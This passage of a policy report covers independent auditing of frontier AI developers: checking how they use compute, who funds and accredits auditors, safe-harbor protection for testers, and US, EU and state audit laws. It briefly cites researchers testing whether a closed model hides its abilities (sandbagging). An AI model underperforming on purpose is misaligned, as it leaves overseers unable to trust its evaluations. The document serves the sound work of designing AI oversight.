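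Dean and Larsen propose that companies publish descriptions of perhaps 30 projects classified as non-capability work. The auditor would choose them at random, giving projects that used more compute a greater chance of selection. If 10 percent of the compute in the non-capability category actually went to capability work, 30 independent draws would include some of that work 96 percent of the time. At 2 percent, the chance would be only 45 percent. Someone would also have to recognise the capability work from the description. An embedded evaluator who could read the code and talk to the team would be more likely to recognise it than a member of the public.

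Another approach relies less on the safety label. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives the example of requiring at least 70 percent of compute for outside customers and 25 percent for transparent safety research, which leaves at most 5 percent for everything else. Auditors can check the customers' share against accounts and payments. Even if they couldn't trust the safety label at all, they would know that no more than 30 percent of compute had gone to capability research inside the company. As Lifland points out, they would still need to check that nobody was using the models sold to customers for AI research and bringing the results back into the company.

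Any definition based on compute will miss a good idea that takes little compute to find. Westover and Sheffield consider it unimportant how a company classifies activities that use very little compute. That is reasonable for an account of how the company uses its chips, but a researcher could discover a much more efficient training method in a few small experiments. The discovery would hardly appear in the figures until the company used the method in a large run.

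## Who should pay for shared safety infrastructure, run it and decide who may use it?

An auditor who checks a company's computing records or tests its models needs money, equipment and permission, and whoever supplies them can influence the result. Four kinds of organisation do or support this work: government institutes, independent non-profits, bodies that AI companies fund jointly, and commercial auditors. None of them has both secure funding and full independence, and small research groups have trouble getting access through any of them.

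### Four models

The UK's AISI, the clearest example of a government institute, assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. Taxpayers fund it, so a company that dislikes its findings can't cut its funding, but ministers can change its task. In 2025 the US government refocused its institute, CAISI, on national security, including the search for hidden malicious behaviour in adversaries' AI systems. A researcher who studies emotional dependence on chatbots would probably get little help from an institute with that mandate.

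METR is an independent non-profit that took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment. A non-profit can study questions that neither companies nor ministers want asked, but it depends on donors and on the goodwill of the companies it studies.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023. They and several charities also set up a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety research. The Forum sees three purposes for outside assessments: confirming that a company's own tests are sound, testing its claims with independent methods, and adding to its staff's capacity. All three start from what the company has already done, so an industry body may be slow to support research on problems that its members have ignored.

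Irregular, a commercial company, specialises in cybersecurity evaluations. Commercial auditors can grow quickly when demand rises, since they can raise money from investors and charge for their work, but their customers are often the companies they test.

The table gives a rough judgement of each model.

| | Government institute (AISI) | Non-profit (METR) | Industry body (Frontier Model Forum) | Commercial auditor (Irregular) |
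|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Strong from companies, weak from ministers | Strong on funding, weaker on access | Weak | Depends on who chooses and pays |
| Security | Strong, with help from state cyber specialists | Limited by staff numbers | Relies on its members | Can be strong, but varies between firms |
| Continuity of funding | Until political priorities change | Until donors leave | While members agree | While clients want audits or the law requires them |
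| Technical skill | Broad | Deep, but few people | Borrowed from members | Deep in a speciality |
| Openness to small users | Free software, no access to closed models | Published methods | Some grants | Mainly paying clients |

### Paying auditors without buying the result

Supporters of AI audits often compare them with financial audits. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* argues that accounting firms stake their reputations on what they sign, and cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed because it had approved the energy company Enron's accounts. But the fear of ruin did not stop Andersen from approving false accounts, and investors had already lost their money by the time the firm failed.

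Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend stronger protection than reputation. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties to AI companies, and standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. They also call for urgent work on paying auditors in ways that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

A government could fund audits and shared equipment through a levy on large developers. The AI safety laws of New York and Illinois require these companies to help cover the cost of administering them, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). If five companies each spent $3.3 billion a year on AI development and paid 0.1 percent of it into a common fund, the fund would receive about $16.5 million a year. A tenth of that would give small users 66 awards of 10,000 GPU-hours at the $2.50 rate used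 earlier.

A levy makes auditors more independent only if the company can't choose its own auditor or end the contract. Someone also has to check that the auditors are competent. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created after Enron's collapse. Their proposed body would be a non-profit that sets standards, subject to government approval, and can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also want AI companies, charities, investors and insurers to fund public assessments of how good the audits are.

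Governments can create demand for audits even without a levy. Brundage and colleagues suggest making audits a condition of selling AI to the public sector, with the strictest requirements for health and defence. This would give companies a commercial reason to cooperate, though it wouldn't cover models that a company uses only internally.

### One application from start to finish

Suppose two researchers at a British university want to test whether a closed model hides its abilities. They ask for access to the model before its release, and for 10,000 GPU-hours, worth about $25,000, to develop their methods on open-weight models. No single organisation can approve both requests.

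| Step | Who decides | On what criteria | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The university's ethics and legal offices | Risk, insurance, freedom to publish | The developer insists on a right to block publication |
| Computing time | UKRI, through the AIRR Gateway | New use of AI, expected output, government priorities, then partly a lottery | The project lands in a low tier or loses the draw |
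| Access to the model | The developer | Usually unpublished; probably skill, reputation and usefulness | The developer prefers an evaluator it already knows |
| Security vetting | The developer or a neutral host | Identity, equipment, outside interests | The researchers lack secure equipment or can't work on site |
| Scope and timing | The developer | Release date, staff time, trade secrets | Access comes too late or covers too little |
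| Publication | The researchers, with redactions by the developer | Confidentiality and public safety | The developer removes the main evidence |

The computing time is easier to get than access to the closed model. UKRI publishes its criteria, usually decides within about a month, and offers exactly this amount through its entry-level route. But the researchers can't use that time to run the closed model, so if the developer refuses access, they can finish only half of their project.

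Timing is also a problem, because testers have recently had three or four days with some new models before release, while a Gateway award lasts three months. If the researchers waited for an offer of access before applying for chips, the model would probably be public before UKRI replied. So they would have to develop and debug the test on open-weight models first, without knowing whether they would ever use it on the closed model.

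The two researchers' best chance may be to join a larger auditor's team. Brundage and colleagues recommend subcontracting and consortia when one organisation lacks the necessary expertise. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would let licensed auditors do this while remaining responsible for the whole assessment. The auditor could provide the secure equipment and the contract, and the researchers could provide the sandbagging test. They would still need the auditor's permission, but the auditor may have more reason than the developer to want their test.

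Under *The FRONTIER Act* (Rep. Lori Trahan's office, 2026), a developer could give outside evaluators early access to a model before publishing a report about it. The bill would require a report when a company deploys a model, but giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment.

### Accreditation, conflicts of interest and appeals

Companies and the public can use accreditation to identify competent auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose several tiers, with separate endorsements for specialities. A pair of researchers could then qualify to test AI models for hidden abilities without showing that they can also audit a data centre's security, whereas a single demanding licence would exclude them.

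The FRONTIER Act would create such a licence for what it calls independent verification organisations. Applicants would have to explain their methods, list their subcontractors, show that their staff are qualified and prove their independence from the AI industry. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would grant the licences. The Under Secretary would have to revoke one if the auditor's methods became obsolete, a real possibility since AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, as Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

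An auditor would also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected against catastrophe, unless it could show that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to act. This rule would give auditors a strong reason to report bad news. It could also encourage them to protect themselves by listing every conceivable weakness, which would make the serious ones harder to find.

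For the bill's annual compliance audits, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the result. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law that first made such audits compulsory. That law has similar rules on conflicts and payment. Under both sets of rules, auditors can still hope to be hired again the next year, which may matter more to them than a bonus for a favourable report.

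People also move between auditing, government and industry. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for people moving between AI companies and audit jobs, in either direction. One writer of *Trust but Verify*, the report on California's law by Singer and colleagues, has since joined Anthropic. Another has joined the state office that receives incident reports, and a member of the report's advisory group has joined OpenAI. These moves are not evidence that the report was biased. In such a small field, a long waiting period would keep many of the best-qualified people out of auditing.

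Security vetting has a similar drawback. The FRONTIER Act would let a developer require auditors to work on its premises and restrict their copying and note-taking. Those limits can protect trade secrets, but an auditor without notes will have trouble documenting a finding that the developer disputes. A neutral host could store the notes securely and release them to a regulator if the auditor and developer disagreed.

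Applicants who are refused have little protection. The bill's section on licensing rules gives rejected auditors no appeal, so they would presumably have to challenge the decision in court under general administrative law. By contrast, a developer under an emergency order to restrict a model could seek an expedited hearing and then go to court, according to the bill's *Section-by-Section Summary* (Rep. Lori Trahan's office, 2026). A simple appeal for auditors and researchers would require written reasons for the refusal and a second decision by someone who had not made the first.

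### Safe harbor for good-faith testing

Researchers who test public models without an invitation need protection from the companies that run them. Someone who sends a chatbot 5,000 dangerous requests to see which ones it refuses looks much like an attacker. The company could suspend the researcher's account before the study is finished or threaten to sue for breaching its terms.

In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a legal and technical "safe harbor" for researchers who test in good faith and follow rules for disclosing flaws. Companies would promise not to sue these researchers and would not suspend their accounts for the testing. A university or another trusted organisation could vouch for researchers in advance, so the company would not choose all of its own critics. Researchers could also appeal against a suspension. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

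Companies and governments have adopted parts of the idea. Several AI companies already protected security researchers before the proposal, but often only for work on conventional software flaws. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting flaws, published a version for AI testing that other companies can adopt. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has the broadest commitment. Its signatories promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against qualifying evaluators who meet conditions such as not deliberately misusing confidential user data.

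US copyright law has changed less. In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress refused a proposed exemption for research on AI trustworthiness, largely because the main obstacle was companies' control of their platforms rather than the copyright rule at issue. Researchers therefore still depend heavily on company promises.

Brundage and colleagues support safe harbors for auditors who follow established good practice, but want to avoid a gap in which nobody is liable for harm. Anthropic's test incidents show that an evaluator's mistake can harm outsiders who never agreed to the test. A safe harbor could stop the developer from suing while still letting those outsiders claim compensation. It would not help the two researchers get access to a model before release, because it protects only testing done with access they already have.

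### What the law requires

Under the EU's code, developers of the most capable models should use qualified outside evaluators as well as their own staff. A developer may skip outside evaluation if the new model is at least as safe as a similar one already assessed, or if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none. The second exception is another reason to train more evaluators, since a shortage lets more developers skip outside evaluation.

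Signatories also promise to give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to models already on the market, and to publish the criteria for choosing them. This could help small groups, though usually after a model's release. The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the AI Act and show how they do so by other means. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could enforce these duties from August 2026.

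US states have gone further than the federal government, which does not require audits. ML Strategies reports that an executive order of 2 June 2026 directed agencies to set up a voluntary pre-release framework for frontier models.

| Place | Main provision on outside audits | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | A yearly audit for frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Law signed in July; audits start in January 2028 |
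| California | Working groups to set standards, and a register of AI auditors | Laws signed by September |
| Virginia | A study of how to license auditors | Law passed; a licensing bill could follow in early 2027 |
| US Congress | Yearly audits for large developers, and continuing assessment of the largest by licensed auditors | In committee in September |

The Illinois audits cover compliance with the state's law, including the company's internal controls. An audit can therefore find that a company followed its own safety plan even if the plan was poor. The company must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days and send the report to state officials. Cooley notes that the findings could also become evidence in investigations and lawsuits, so companies may want their lawyers to control what auditors write.

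Governor Newsom has signed two California laws that create a framework for third-party AI auditors (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). The laws don't yet require anyone to hire an auditor. A pending bill, the Assure Act, would place outside safety auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development (Washenko, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, 2026).

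The FRONTIER Act would go furthest. Its compliance audits would apply to developers with revenue above $50 million that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. Developers with revenue above $5 billion that have spent $10 billion on AI development over the same period would also have to hire a licensed auditor for continuing assessment. The auditor would judge whether each model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is much harder than judging whether the company followed its plan. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce.

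LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists six sponsors from both parties and a referral to two House committees on 23 July. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that no AI bill had reached the House floor by mid-September, and none appears to have received a vote there since. OpenAI supports parts of the FRONTIER Act, the first time it has backed a federal requirement for outside assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

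The bill would also override state auditing rules, including those in Illinois, and that could delay audits. If Congress passed it in June 2027, the first federal compliance audits would be due in June 2028, five months after the Illinois audits were supposed to start. One national standard would be simpler for auditors and companies, and Congress could adopt it without the delay by leaving state audits in place until the federal ones begin.

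Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, objects that the bill doesn't secure records made at the time of each decision or truly independent checks, so oversight would begin too late. The first objection matters because a yearly auditor can't reconstruct a training decision that nobody wrote down. The second is harder to assess because the Under Secretary would write many of the detailed rules later, but the bill does require a yearly report to Congress on whether the licensed auditors remain independent.

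### Countries with little computing power

Researchers in most countries can't use AIRR or NAIRR. The International Science Council (2026) finds that foreign grants and multinational companies provide most of the money for AI research in Kenya, so outsiders strongly influence what Kenyan researchers study.

Kenya belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), along with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco* quotes a Kenyan envoy who hoped it would spread knowledge and prevent fragmented rules. In December 2025 the members renamed it and focused on the science of evaluation, with the UK as coordinator, according to the Department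 for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

Members mainly share knowledge and software. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a meeting in Seoul where AISI showed its Engineering Playbook and the network completed its first guidance for outside evaluators. The guidance covers how to choose a benchmark, make results comparable, bring out a model's full ability, and keep useful logs. Members have also published advice on specific problems. France's institute, for example, suggests that evaluators with few resources first identify the decision a test should inform, then start with a cheap test and test in more depth only if it finds something.

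The members have also run joint tests, including one that compared models in ten languages, among them Kiswahili. A country with little computing power can do this work well, because it requires people who know the language more than it requires chips. If a model writes 500 tokens in reply to each of 1,000 Kiswahili questions, the output costs about $20 at Claude Fable 5.2's price. Translating the questions and judging the answers would cost far more.

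Nothing in AISI's account suggests that members pool computing power or access to unreleased models. Kenya can use Inspect for free, but hosting a trillion-parameter model still costs about $6,720 a week. Kenya may also lack the most sensitive tests. Canada's institute recommends being open about methods but withholding dangerous biological and cybersecurity datasets. Withholding them from the public is sensible, but it could also leave poorer members without them. The network could set aside some hours on members' supercomputers for joint projects and let vetted staff from any member use sensitive tests at a secure site.

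### Central control or company control?

A central facility could negotiate with developers on behalf of many small users and give them all the same security and support. The main risk is capture, in which the facility starts to serve those it is supposed to check. A facility that depends on a few AI companies for money, models and its staff's next jobs would be reluctant to offend them. A government could also press it to protect a favoured domestic company.

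The facility might also shut out critics. California's new law already bars anyone who isn't registered from offering or conducting an AI audit. If officials interpreted "audit" broadly, a journalist or academic might need the state's permission to test a public chatbot and publish the result. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people." Registration should therefore be required for selling or signing official audits, but not for independent research.

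Companies know their systems best and already protect their models, but if everything is left to them, they can favour lenient testers, avoid awkward questions and end the arrangement whenever it becomes inconvenient. They also have little reason to spend staff time on two unknown researchers.

An independent board could decide who may test a model while the developer keeps the weights on its own machines or in an enclave, and a levy could pay for the testers' work. Attackers would gain much less by breaking into the board's systems, because no weights would be stored there. To limit capture, the board could publish its reasons for each refusal and fill a few testing places by lottery among qualified applicants, as UKRI already does for some computing time. A developer could still object to a tester on security grounds, but it would have to prove its case to the board.
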